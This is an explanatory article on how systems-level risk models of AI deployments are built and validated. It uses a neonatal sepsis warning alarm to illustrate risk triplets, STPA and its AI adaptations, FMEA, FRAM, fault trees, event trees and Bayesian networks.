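# Systems-level risk modelling of AI: how models of risk in real deployments are built and validated

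## What a systems-level risk model of AI describes

Systems-level risk modelling is the practice of working out how using an artificial intelligence (AI) system could lead to harm. The analyst examines the algorithm as well as the data that feed it, the people who act on its output and the organisation that employs them. Most of the methods come from older safety-critical industries, especially nuclear power and aviation. A warning system for infection in newborns shows what these methods add to ordinary testing.

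### One AI model, different wards

Late-onset sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that affects preterm infants after their first days of life. Its early signs resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often confirm it late. But treating every suspected case with antibiotics exposes many uninfected infants to side effects. For *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction* (2023), van den Berg, Medina and colleagues trained an algorithm on the heart rate and blood oxygen of 292 infected infants and 1,497 controls at a Dutch hospital. The algorithm's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.73 when doctors first suspected infection, meaning that it would rank an infected infant above an uninfected one 73% of the time. In a simulation of hourly predictions over each infant's whole stay, it flagged at least 47% of the infected infants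 before their doctors suspected infection, with a limit of three alarms a day, the point at which the team expected alarm fatigue to set in.

Another hospital could install the same algorithm and get different results. One reason is the data feed. *A machine learning system enables just-in-time risk-stratified sepsis evaluations* (Kumar, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar score, the pulse oximetry warning system (POWS), on infants in St Louis whom staff already suspected of having sepsis. The hospital recorded vital signs every five seconds, compared with every two seconds in an earlier validation, and the researchers averaged the score over one hour, while the original version smoothed it over four. The score detected 5 of 21 infections with the alarm threshold from the earlier literature, and 15 with a lower threshold fitted to the hospital's own data. Results also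 varied with the infants' age. At the lower threshold, the score detected 92% of infections in infants below 32 weeks of postmenstrual age and 20% in those at 36 weeks or more, though the older group had only five infections.

Staffing is another reason. A limit of three alarms a day is an assumption about how much attention nurses and doctors can spare, and a short-staffed ward may reach its limit sooner.

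A systems-level model also describes how people rely on the AI. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses the Dutch system while it ran in the background and clinicians made their diagnoses without it. The paper models two versions of the future ward. In one, doctors may consult the alarm or ignore it. In the other, the hospital requires them to follow it, so a nominally advisory tool in effect controls the diagnosis. In either ward, infants could die because a doctor trusted or misread an imperfect alarm, even if the algorithm did well in an accuracy audit.

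### The terms

The trained algorithm in this example is the *AI model*, the component that turns inputs into predictions, text or recommendations. The *AI system* is the model together with the monitors, the software, the alarm display and any other tools the model works through. The *socio-technical system* around it consists of the doctors, nurses and laboratory, the hospital's rules, and the developers who supply and update the software. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the AI system because tools and interfaces contribute to the risk, as the wards illustrate. The newborn alarm is also an example of *decision support*, an AI system that informs a decision a person formally makes.

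A *loss* is an outcome that the people affected want to avoid. The losses Rismani and colleagues list for the newborn unit include death or injury of an infant, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and breach of a patient's privacy. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions, such as a doctor misunderstanding the alarm or diagnosing sepsis too late. Analysts look for hazards that somebody in the system can influence. The hospital has some control over late diagnosis, for example, but cannot eliminate infection. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) instead defines a hazard as any potential source of harm, including an AI model's capabilities.

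A *risk pathway* is the chain of causes from a first fault to a loss. For example, if the training data include a test that doctors order only once they suspect sepsis, the AI model learns to detect the doctors' suspicion and scores well in testing. On the ward, it gives no alert until somebody is already worried, and a doctor who has come to trust it waits too long. Rismani and colleagues include this flaw in the data among their hazards, and the Dutch developers took care to exclude such variables.

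A *threat model* is a risk model of deliberate harm, such as an intruder tampering with the monitor feed. Some authors also use the term for accidents. Chin objects that the term implies an adversary, and many AI risks have none.

### Risk as a set of triplets

A list of pathways does not yet amount to a statement of risk. The definition most analysts start from comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who separate risk from hazard with the example of an ocean. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. In a rowboat the risk is great; in a large liner it is small, because the ship is a safeguard. To analyse risk, they argue, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

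R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the newborn unit, with scenarios adapted from Rismani and colleagues, the set might begin like this:

| Scenario | What its likelihood depends on | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An infected infant triggers no alarm and the doctor takes the silence as reassurance | Infections missed at this ward's threshold; the doctor's reliance on the alarm | Late treatment, injury or death |
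| A false alarm prompts the doctor to prescribe antibiotics | Rate of false alarms; whether the doctor checks other evidence first | Side effects, wasted time |
| Frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore or disable the alerts | Alarms per shift; number of staff | A later, true alarm goes unanswered |
| Anything the analyst has not thought of | Judgement, plus the fact that it has not happened yet | Unknown |

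The last row is Kaplan and Garrick's reply to a critic who says that every list of scenarios is incomplete and therefore worthless. They agree that every list is incomplete, so they add a residual category for the missing scenarios and ask what probability it deserves. This replaces a vague worry with a question about evidence, but the analyst still does not know what is in the category, and for a new technology it may hold most of the risk.

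They also reject the common formula that risk is probability *times* consequence. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a hundred deaths and a 1-in-10 chance of one death both multiply out to 0.1 expected deaths, yet few people would regard them as the same risk. To keep such differences in view, Kaplan and Garrick rank the scenarios by damage and add up, for each, its own probability and those of everything worse:

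Pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_N

Plotted against damage, these sums form a falling "risk curve", from which a reader can take the chance of damage at least as bad as any given amount. (The scenarios must not overlap, or the same event would count twice.)

They use "probability" to mean a degree of belief and "frequency" to mean the measured result of repeated trials. An analyst can therefore assign a probability to an event that has never occurred. That probability describes the analyst's state of knowledge, and someone still has to check whether that knowledge is sound.

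People disagree about whether a risk model needs numbers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Chin quotes it, defines risk modelling as specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want both scenarios and estimates, though they accept qualitative ratings where measurement fails. They argue that without estimates, nobody can weigh one risk against another or against its costs.

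### Why an accuracy score is only an input

The first row of the table shows where a test result belongs in a risk model. For each infected infant, the probability of that scenario ending in injury or death is a product of three terms:

(chance of no alarm) × (chance that silence delays the doctor) × (chance that the delay causes injury or death)

Accuracy testing gives the first term. At its better threshold, the St Louis score missed 6 of 21 infections, or 29%. The risk also depends on how much doctors rely on the score. The two rates below are invented to illustrate this. If the lack of an alert delays the doctor in 1% of missed cases, about 3 treatments are delayed per 1,000 infections. If it delays the doctor in 50% of them, about 143 are delayed, which is fifty times the risk at the same accuracy.

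Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI publish scores on tests of skills such as hacking. Touzet and colleagues describe such scores as "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". The scores do not measure harm or likelihood, and they leave out who would attack, what they would target, and how. Jackson and colleagues add that a benchmark is better evidence that a capability exists than of how often people will use it or what effect that will have.

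How well a score measures risk depends on what stands between the AI model's output and the loss. Rismani and colleagues also studied an experimental insulin pump in which an AI model sets the dose with no clinician in between. Errors there reach the patient almost directly, so accuracy is much closer to a measure of risk. A very low capability score can also rule out a pathway to loss for as long as the AI model lacks a skill that the pathway requires. A high score is harder to interpret without the rest of the risk model.

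### Two lineages

Analysts can draw on two traditions when they fill in the triplets. The probabilistic one goes back to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the likelihood and consequences of a major accident at a nuclear power plant. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Norman Rasmussen, the engineer who led the study, proposed calculating the probabilities of a huge number of chains of component failures and combining them into one estimate. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, the branching diagrams used in such calculations.

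The other tradition is system safety. The form that analysts now apply to AI comes largely from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she argued that new technology was changing how accidents happen, and that explanations had to include social and organisational structures. In a later book she wrote that safety is "a system property, not a component property", a line that *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on her work, treats as central. A system can cause a loss even when every part does what its designers intended, because the parts can interact in ways nobody planned for. Her hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), therefore examines control and feedback between people, software and organisations. Leveson (2013) reports that STPA finds more causes than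 older techniques, including many that involve no component failure.

Leveson (2026) has since hardened her criticism, arguing in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that fault trees and standard probabilistic assessment rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. The newborn ward example partly supports her, because an analyst who looked only for broken parts would miss an over-trusted alarm. Jackson and colleagues, who favour quantification, concede that classical methods assume analysts can specify failures in advance, which fits open-ended AI poorly. But a hospital that can afford only one remedy has to know whether over-trust is a bigger danger than alarm fatigue, and it cannot learn that from a control diagram alone. The traditions are better at different parts of the triplet, system safety at finding scenarios and probabilistic analysis at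 weighing them.

### Three things to validate

People who say an AI product has been "validated" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

*Is the AI model accurate?* Validating an AI model means comparing its outputs with the truth, preferably on data from a place or period that its developers did not use, which researchers call external validation. *Cardiorespiratory signature of neonatal sepsis*, by Kausch and colleagues, did this for AI models of the POWS type across three neonatal units. In *Validation of three late-onset sepsis prediction models* (2024), researchers tested three other predictors on 49 infants in their own unit, 12 of whom had sepsis. The best AUC was 0.85 for sepsis within the next three hours, but over the whole stay, no predictor was right in more than 38% of its alarms. Neither study could show what doctors would do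 with the alarms.

Validating the safety of a deployed system means showing that, with a particular staff, data feed and set of rules, losses stay within limits that those responsible accept. The evidence has to come from use, and preferably from a comparison with similar patients treated without the AI system. Kumar and colleagues cite a randomised trial of an older heart-rate score for newborns, which linked the score to a 22% lower risk of sepsis-related death. Unlike an AUC, this result is evidence about outcomes, but it applies to very small infants in the hospitals that took part. A unit with older infants or fewer nurses cannot assume the same benefit.

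A risk model can be wrong about the future by omitting a pathway that later causes harm or by misjudging how often a pathway leads to harm. Validating the model means checking its scenarios and likelihoods against what happens. The *Reactor Safety Study* did well on scenarios but badly on likelihoods. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, relates in an account also titled *The Reactor Safety Study* that reviewers called some of the study's calculations "indefensible" and the Commission disavowed its executive summary. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had named as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

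Insurers can compare a flood forecast with past floods, but Jackson and colleagues see no such record for the gravest AI risks. The catastrophes that concern AI analysts have not occurred, and risk models are meant to help prevent them. The researchers propose partial substitutes, such as testing whether the result changes sharply when one input changes, or whether the ranking of the main drivers stays the same with different experts. A risk model that fails these tests is fragile, while one that passes is consistent but may still be wrong.

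Even in everyday deployments, harm can be too rare to check a risk model against. Hospitals see sepsis all the time, but the St Louis study found only 21 cases in about eleven months. If a risk model estimated that trusting an alarm that failed to sound caused one death per 1,000 infections, a unit of that size would have one such death roughly every forty years on average.

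## Modelling a deployment as a control structure

Analysts have to identify a risk pathway before they can estimate how often it leads to harm. In system safety, they do this by drawing the deployment as a set of controllers and looking for ways control could fail. This procedure is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and it is based on Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP).

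### Accidents as failures of control

Older methods of hazard analysis explain an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes, the tank bursts and fragments injure a worker. Engineers prevent the accident by breaking the chain, perhaps with a stronger metal or a barrier around the tank. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that this approach works only if each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole system. This assumption was close enough to true for electromechanical equipment, but it often fails for systems that combine software and people.

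In STAMP, accidents happen when nothing enforces a constraint that safety requires, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. The control that enforces a constraint can be an interlock on a machine, a maintenance procedure, a regulator or a court.

A *controller* is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that makes decisions to achieve a goal. It sends control actions to a *controlled process*, which might be a machine, a patient or another controller. *Feedback* is the information that comes back about the state of that process. The controller's *process model* is its picture of the process, which may be wrong. Analysts usually call a human controller's process model a mental model.

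A wrong process model can cause an accident even when no part is broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer had to switch off the thrusters at touchdown. The legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the sensors signalled touchdown while the craft was still in the air. The computer's process model then showed the craft on the ground, so the computer shut down the thrusters, as it should have done after a real landing. Leveson and Thomas identify the craft as the Mars Polar Lander and say it was 40 metres up at that moment.

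### Losses, hazards and the boundary

In the first step of STPA, the analyst lists everyone with a stake in the system, finds out what they value and restates each value as a loss. For the Dutch sepsis alarm, Rismani and colleagues list the infants, their parents, doctors and nurses, hospital managers and the development team. The main paper gives four losses, and the full analysis adds a fifth, a loss of quality in either the care or the technology.

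These losses can conflict. The alarm's developers wanted to detect sepsis earlier. NL AIC, the Dutch AI coalition, describes a related prototype at University Medical Center Utrecht meant to reduce antibiotic use. In 60% of cases there, doctors had given antibiotics as a precaution and the blood test then came back negative. A threshold low enough to catch most infections early will also prompt some needless treatment, so the hospital has to weigh the two losses before anyone can call it safe.

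The next step is to name the hazards. Rismani and colleagues give three for the use of the alarm on the ward: the physician misunderstands the output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late. This wording departs from the handbook, in which Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to describe a state of the whole system and leave individual components for later, because naming one cause early makes others easy to overlook. The third hazard, for example, mentions only the physician, but rewording it as "an infected infant goes untreated for more than a set number of hours" would also cover a pharmacy that sends the drug late.

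Inverting a hazard produces a safety constraint. In this case, an infected infant must receive treatment within that number of hours, and clinicians have to supply the number. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" in their aircraft examples where engineers have not yet set a value.

The analyst also draws a boundary around the parts of the system that its designers can influence. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for the sepsis alarm, around data collection and processing, the AI model's development and evaluation, and its use on the ward.

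### Drawing the control structure

A control structure is a diagram with the highest authority at the top. Arrows pointing down are control actions and arrows pointing up are feedback. The diagram shows who can instruct whom, but it does not imply that anybody obeys or that messages arrive.

The two versions of the newborn ward produce different diagrams. When the alarm is optional, the physician is at the top of the diagram and the alarm is feedback. The physician has two control actions: ordering a blood culture from the laboratory, and diagnosing and treating the infant. When the alarm is compulsory, the AI system moves above the physician and the alarm becomes a third control action.

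An analyst who puts the alarm in the wrong place in the control structure will probably still find the main dangers. Leveson and Thomas point out that an analyst who mistakes a control action for feedback will usually find the same problem one step later, when looking for faults in the feedback. The placement matters more for accountability, because a hospital that makes the alarm compulsory has taken over part of a decision for which it may still hold the physician responsible.

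Analysts can use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's brake controller must pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect skids. On the ward, a physician who must treat infections promptly needs to know how likely an infection is and whether the AI system is currently calculating a score for this infant. If the screen shows only alarms, the physician can't be sure the system is calculating a score.

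### Twelve unsafe control actions

The analyst then looks for contexts in which each control action would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways: the controller omits the action, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions across three relationships on the ward.

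| Control action | Omitted | Unsafe when taken | Mistimed or excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alerts physician | No alarm when risk is high | False alarm | Late alarm; too many alarms |
| Physician orders blood culture from laboratory | No test when the infant needs one | Unnecessary test | Test too late; test too early |
| Physician diagnoses and treats infant | No diagnosis or treatment when sepsis is present | Treatment based on a misread alarm | Treatment too late; treatment too early |

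Leveson and Thomas say the four categories are provably complete, but the finished table can still be incomplete because the analyst has to think of the contexts.

A full entry consists of the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. For a missed alarm, it might read: "The early-warning system does not provide the high-risk alarm while an infant is developing sepsis [late diagnosis]." The context has to describe what is actually true. If the analyst wrote "while the system wrongly rates the infant as low-risk", the entry would already include a possible cause, and other causes would be harder to see.

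The entry stays in the table even if an alert doctor would probably spot the infection. STPA is a worst-case method, and Leveson and Thomas keep unsafe actions on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail too.

### From a missed alarm to a requirement

In the last step, the analyst explains how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a safe one could fail to take effect. These explanations are called loss scenarios. Beginners can get stuck here, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, similar to the one for unsafe control actions. The structure also gives reviewers a way to look for gaps.

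Rismani and colleagues trace missed infections largely to missing or delayed feedback between the AI system and the physician, which leads the physician to believe the infant is healthier than it is. An invented case shows how several causes could combine to produce that result.

Suppose a physician starts treating an infant for sepsis five hours late because no alarm sounded. Working backwards, the analyst finds four contributing causes:

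- **Interface.** The screen was blank. It is blank when the score is low and also when the software has no fresh data, so the physician took a gap in monitoring for good news.
- **AI model.** The AI model had calculated a low score. Its arithmetic was correct for the numbers it received, and a test on complete records would not have revealed a problem.
- **Data.** The numbers were old. The oxygen probe had slipped off the infant's foot, and the software had carried the last good reading forward.
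- **Staffing.** The monitor had signalled the loose probe, but the nurse was covering twice the usual number of infants and that signal was one of dozens.

A further cause arises during development if the developers tested the AI system only on tidy data. Rismani and colleagues call this a flawed process model on the developers' side. The developers simulate a ward using idealised data or assumptions about how clinicians behave, and then misjudge how the system will perform on a real ward.

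Rismani and colleagues end their guideline at the scenarios and leave writing requirements out of scope. For this case, a requirement could be: "If the AI system has received no valid oxygen reading for ten minutes, it must replace the infant's score with the words 'no score' and notify the assigned nurse. If the nurse does not respond within five minutes, the system must notify a second member of staff." The times are placeholders for clinicians to set. Unlike "staff must remain vigilant", this requirement can be tested by unplugging a probe and timing what happens, once on a well-staffed day shift and once at night.

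The software half of the test gives a clear pass or fail, but the staffing half is weaker evidence because people who know about a drill respond faster than usual. The requirement also creates a new control action, the notification, which can be late or too frequent. If probes slip often, notifications could use up the ward's limit of three alarms a day, and the ward would need a better probe instead.

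### Adapting STPA to opaque and changing AI

Engineers developed STPA for systems such as aircraft, where people largely agree on what counts as unsafe and designers can specify what each part should do. Neither condition holds for a text-to-image generator. Rismani and colleagues therefore adapted STPA into a guideline, the Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), based on the sepsis alarm, the experimental insulin pump and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

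PHASE keeps the four steps but broadens the losses that analysts consider. These include social harms, such as a loss of privacy, justice or creative diversity, as well as safety and performance. Listing the losses at the start makes an omission easier to see and challenge, though it doesn't guarantee that the analysis will be thorough.

The larger change is that PHASE puts the boundary around the processes of development and use, rather than around the AI model alone. Developers told the researchers that they had limited insight into what their models learned internally and limited control over it, so a boundary around the model alone would enclose little that anyone could adjust. For the image generator, even "use of the platform" proved too vague, because people can use the platform for almost anything. The researchers narrowed the boundary to making and sharing a particular storyboard.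 Within that boundary, people can change the prompt, the filters that block harmful requests and images, and the decision to publish.

PHASE also adds a type of loss scenario in which the AI system changes faster than its safeguards. Developers might retrain it, or people might use it for something new. The Dutch team built the sepsis algorithm with data from infants born at 32 weeks of pregnancy or earlier. If the hospital later used it for infants born at 35 weeks, every component could work as before, but the evidence for the alarm would no longer apply.

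These changes let analysts work around an opaque AI model without making it less opaque. A control diagram can list "the filter lets a harmful image through", but analysts have to test the system to find out which prompts produce such images. None of the three cases involves an AI agent that carries out long tasks on its own. Rismani and colleagues expect PHASE to help with such agents by showing where people lack control, but they have not tried it.

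Some systems change themselves while they run. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) separates the part that does the work from the part that modifies it, because the modifying part can cause hazards too. It classifies each change by when someone can show that it is safe. If the sepsis alarm switched between thresholds that the hospital had found safe in all conditions, testing before installation would be enough. If one threshold was safe only with enough nurses on duty, the software would have to confirm the staffing before each switch. And if the AI model retrained itself on the ward's own data, nobody could test the next version in advance, so the safety check would have to happen during operation.

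### Extending the analysis into data and training

Most published uses of STPA on machine learning cover only the finished product. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers and found that only two modelled the development process as well as operation. They argue that this focus is too narrow for AI, because the root cause of a bad output may lie in the training data or process, where observers of the finished system cannot see it.

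DeepSTPA extends STPA with control loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying the AI model. An analyst who finds a fault in operation can follow the loops back to the stage where it began. DeepSTPA also treats the layers of a neural network as parts of the control structure.

Qi and colleagues demonstrate the method on an automatic emergency brake that learns by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good decisions. An ordinary control diagram of the car leads to the entry "the AI component does not provide the correct action signal". The extended diagram leads to possible reasons for this failure, such as a developer leaving a secondary goal out of the reward or choosing settings for one layer that discard too much of the image.

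The sepsis alarm shows why the development loops matter. The Dutch team classified infants by blood culture, the current gold standard, and drew its controls from those without a positive result. But a culture can miss an infection, especially when the blood sample is small, as it is with preterm infants. An infected infant with a negative culture could then enter the training data as a healthy one, and the AI model would learn to give similar infants a low score. Unplugging a probe on the ward would not expose this fault. A suitable requirement would be that clinicians review a sample of the control records for signs of infection before training begins.

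PHASE can also find the same fault, but through a separate analysis of data collection. In that analysis, Rismani and colleagues list nine unsafe control actions, including wrongly classifying records as sepsis or control. In one of their loss scenarios, the data team never asked physicians how to process the data. DeepSTPA has the advantage of linking this mistake to the silent alarm in a single diagram.

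The layer-by-layer analysis cannot be applied here because the Dutch algorithm is a logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs with no hidden layers. (Rismani and colleagues call it a linear regression.) The analysis's value for larger AI models is hard to judge from the brake study. Qi and colleagues rate STPA's coverage of hazards as partial and DeepSTPA's as comprehensive, and DeepSTPA as slower and harder to use. But they drew more control actions for DeepSTPA, so they were almost certain to find more, and they do not show that the additional findings would prevent accidents.

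### The same alarm in FMEA and FRAM

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe how analysts list what each part should do and how it could fail. They score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. The failures with the highest numbers come first in the queue for repair. (The paper has the detection score rise as a failure becomes easier to detect. The multiplication makes sense only the other way round, with high scores for failures that are hard to detect.)

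For the slipped probe, an analyst might score severity at 9, likelihood at 4 and detection at 7, which multiply to 252. The product makes faults easy to rank, but it has the weakness that Kaplan and Garrick saw in multiplying probability by consequence. A rare, deadly fault (10, 2 and 5) gets the same score, 100, as a frequent nuisance (2, 10 and 5).

FMEA also works best when something has failed. If the probe stays on and the infant's score peaks just below the threshold the hospital chose, every component has done its job. A careful analyst could still add "threshold set too high" as a failure in the process of configuring the alarm, but a list of the alarm's parts wouldn't prompt the idea.

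The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, starts from everyday work. The analyst describes each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls, then examines how its performance normally varies. Small variations in several activities can reinforce one another, or "resonate", and cause an accident.

| Method | What it would record for the missed alarm | What the hospital could do with it |
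|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The oxygen probe gives no signal, so the infection goes unflagged; priority number 252 | Rank this fault against others and improve the probe |
| STPA | The AI system gives no alarm during an infection, because old data keep the score low and a blank screen hides the gap | Require a "no score" message and name who must respond |
| FRAM | On a busy night the probe check runs late, the score lacks a valid signal and the doctor uses the blank screen to decide whom to see first | Protect the probe check when the ward is busy |

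FRAM is the most likely of the three to capture informal safeguards, such as an experienced nurse who is worried by an infant's colour and calls the doctor without waiting for an alarm. STPA can include the nurse as a controller or a source of feedback, but Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that this framing misses much of how people make decisions together and influence one another.

But FRAM depends on knowing how people work, and at the Dutch hospital no clinician was using the alarm yet. Before deployment, an analyst could describe the present ward in detail but would have to guess how the alarm might change it. STPA suits that stage better because it needs only a proposed division of responsibilities. FMEA is still a sensible choice for the probes, monitors and cables, whose failures are familiar enough to score.

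### Likelihoods, length and the choice of boundary

STPA produces no likelihoods, and its inventors see this as a strength. Leveson and Thomas argue that probability calculations assume random failures, while software and people do not fail at random. They suggest ranking findings by how serious the losses would be instead.

This ranking achieves very little on the newborn ward. Rismani and colleagues link all three clinical hazards to the death or injury of an infant, so all twelve unsafe control actions, from a missed infection to an unnecessary blood test, share the top rank. A hospital can still justify a cheap remedy, such as the "no score" message, without knowing how often probes slip, but it would need to know that to justify a costly one, such as another night nurse.

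The lack of likelihoods matters more because STPA's output is long. Rismani and colleagues found 33 unsafe control actions across their three boundaries for the sepsis alarm. By their rule of thumb, each has two to five loss scenarios, which makes 66 to 165 scenarios for a fairly simple algorithm in one hospital unit. Leveson and Thomas say STPA takes much less time and money than traditional methods. Rismani and colleagues, who are also sympathetic to STPA, count the expertise and time it requires among its limitations. In the 2022 interviews by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 30 practitioners in the technology industry gave their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. The researchers concluded that both methods could add useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

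A long list of scenarios is still workable if readers can navigate it. Each scenario traces back to an unsafe control action, a hazard and a loss, so a reviewer who cares about privacy can read only the scenarios that lead to a privacy loss. PHASE also recommends starting with a diagram of only three or four controllers and controlled processes and four or five control actions, to which analysts add detail later. This keeps the early work manageable but leaves some people out of the first diagram.

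In the sepsis analysis, Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of the ward diagram for simplicity. But nurses would reattach a loose probe, answer an alarm and call the doctor. Adding those three control actions, each with four ways to go wrong, would give the analyst up to twelve more entries to consider, as many as the original analysis found. An analyst could hardly have found the staffing problem in the slipped-probe case from a diagram that left out nurses.

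Analysts' access to information also affects where they draw the boundary. PHASE tells them to consider how much they know about each part of the system. For the sepsis case, the lead author relied mainly on a published paper and conversations with two people who had helped to build the algorithm. Those two would know a great deal about the training data but probably less about a short-staffed night shift. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. This will catch one person's blind spots, but analysts who have all spoken only to developers may share the same ones. The sepsis diagram included no nurses, an omission that a nurse could quickly point out.

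## Putting probabilities on the pathways to harm

A hospital choosing between remedies for its sepsis alarm needs to know how likely each pathway to harm is, which STPA does not show. Analysts usually estimate these likelihoods with a fault tree, an event tree, a bow-tie diagram or a Bayesian network. The ward's figures in the calculations below are invented, except those from the St Louis test of a sepsis score.

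### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome, the *top event*, and works backwards to the faults that could produce it. An AND gate joins faults that must all occur, and an OR gate joins faults that are each sufficient alone. For independent faults, the probabilities are:

AND: p₁ × p₂ × …

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

In this example, the top event is "an infected infant triggers no alert". Suppose the AI model scores 30% of infected infants too low even when its data are good, the oxygen probe slips during 25% of infections, and staff overlook 40% of those slips. An overlooked slip leaves the software working from stale readings, so the alarm stays silent. The AND gate gives 0.25 × 0.40 = 10% for stale data, and the OR gate gives 1 − 0.70 × 0.90 = 37% for the top event. Adding 30% and 10% would give 40%, because it would count infants affected by both failures twice.

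The tree also shows the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of faults that cause the top event. The two in this tree are a low score by itself and a slipped probe that nobody notices. When a cut set contains only one fault, nothing backs up that part of the system.

### Event trees and the cost of reliance

An alarm that fails to sound does no harm if a doctor spots the infection anyway. An event tree covers what happens after such a failure. It runs forwards from a starting event through forks, and the probabilities at each fork add up to 1. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results for paths that end the same way.

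Here the starting event is an infection. The first fork is whether the tool raises an alert, and the second is whether clinicians recognise the infection in time. Before the tool arrived, they missed 30% of cases. With the tool they miss only 10% of the cases that trigger an alert, because the alert prompts them to check. But they miss 50% of the cases that do not, because they have come to rely on the tool and take its silence as reassurance. If the tool detects a share *s* of infections, then:

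missed share = 0.1s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 − 0.4s

The result is below the original 30% only if *s* is greater than 0.5. A tool that detected 45% of infections might look useful in an accuracy test, but a ward using it would miss 32% of them.

With good data, the AI model detects 70% of infections and the ward misses 22%, which is 80 fewer per 1,000 than before. Stale data lower *s*:

| Infections with stale data | Share detected (s) | Missed, with reliance | Missed, if vigilance were independent of the tool |
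|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 0.63 | 24.8% | 17.4% |
| 20% | 0.56 | 27.6% | 18.8% |
| 30% | 0.49 | 30.4% | 20.2% |

In the bottom row the ward would do slightly better without the tool, although the AI model is the same as in the top row.

The last column shows the result if an analyst assumes that clinicians stay as vigilant as before when no alert sounds, and so still miss 30% of those cases. The missed share is then 0.3 − 0.2s, which is below 30% for any tool that detects anything, so a risk model built this way could never lead to a recommendation against installing the tool. The assumption also halves the apparent harm from stale data. Going from no stale data to 10% adds 14 missed cases per 1,000 in the last column, compared with 28 in the column that includes reliance.

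The assumption is tempting because the hospital can find the 30% in its old records, but it can measure the 50% only by observing people who already work with the tool. Even then, it could not attribute the whole difference to reliance on the tool, because the infections the tool misses may also be unusually hard for people to spot.

### Bow-ties and Bayesian networks

A bow-tie diagram puts a fault tree on the left and an event tree on the right. The knot between them is the moment when control is lost, in this case an infection without an alert. The analyst draws the safeguards, or barriers, across the paths. Those on the left, such as a loose-probe signal, prevent the missed alert, and those on the right, such as a nurse's observation or a routine blood test, keep it from leading to harm.

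To calculate with a bow-tie, the analyst multiplies the frequency of each cause by the chance that its barriers fail, combines the results at the knot, and multiplies the combined figure by the chance that the barriers on the right fail. If 10% of the data is stale, 370 of 1,000 infections reach the knot, and clinicians miss half of those, or 185. Many organisations leave out the numbers and use the diagram to show which barriers exist and who maintains them.

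On this ward, the same nurse may be a barrier on both sides. On a short-staffed night, that nurse is more likely to miss a loose probe and also more likely to miss a sick infant. Multiplying the average failure rates wrongly assumes that these failures are independent.

A Bayesian network can represent the shared cause. Each variable is a node, and arrows show which variables influence which. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Suppose half of all infections occur on short-staffed shifts. On those shifts, data are stale in 18% of cases and clinicians miss 70% of infections without an alert. On other shifts, the figures are 2% and 30%. The averages are still 10% and 50%, but the overall share of infections missed rises from 24.8% to 25.9%, with 36% missed on short-staffed shifts and 16% on the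 others.

Analysts can also use the network to infer likely causes from an outcome, through Bayes' rule. If they enter a missed infection, the probability that the shift was short-staffed rises from 50% to 69%. They can use the network to compare remedies too. A perfect data feed would prevent 39 missed cases per 1,000, and fully staffing every shift would prevent 96. The second figure assumes that staffing causes the difference in missed cases between shifts. If short-staffed shifts tend to have sicker infants, extra nurses would prevent fewer missed cases.

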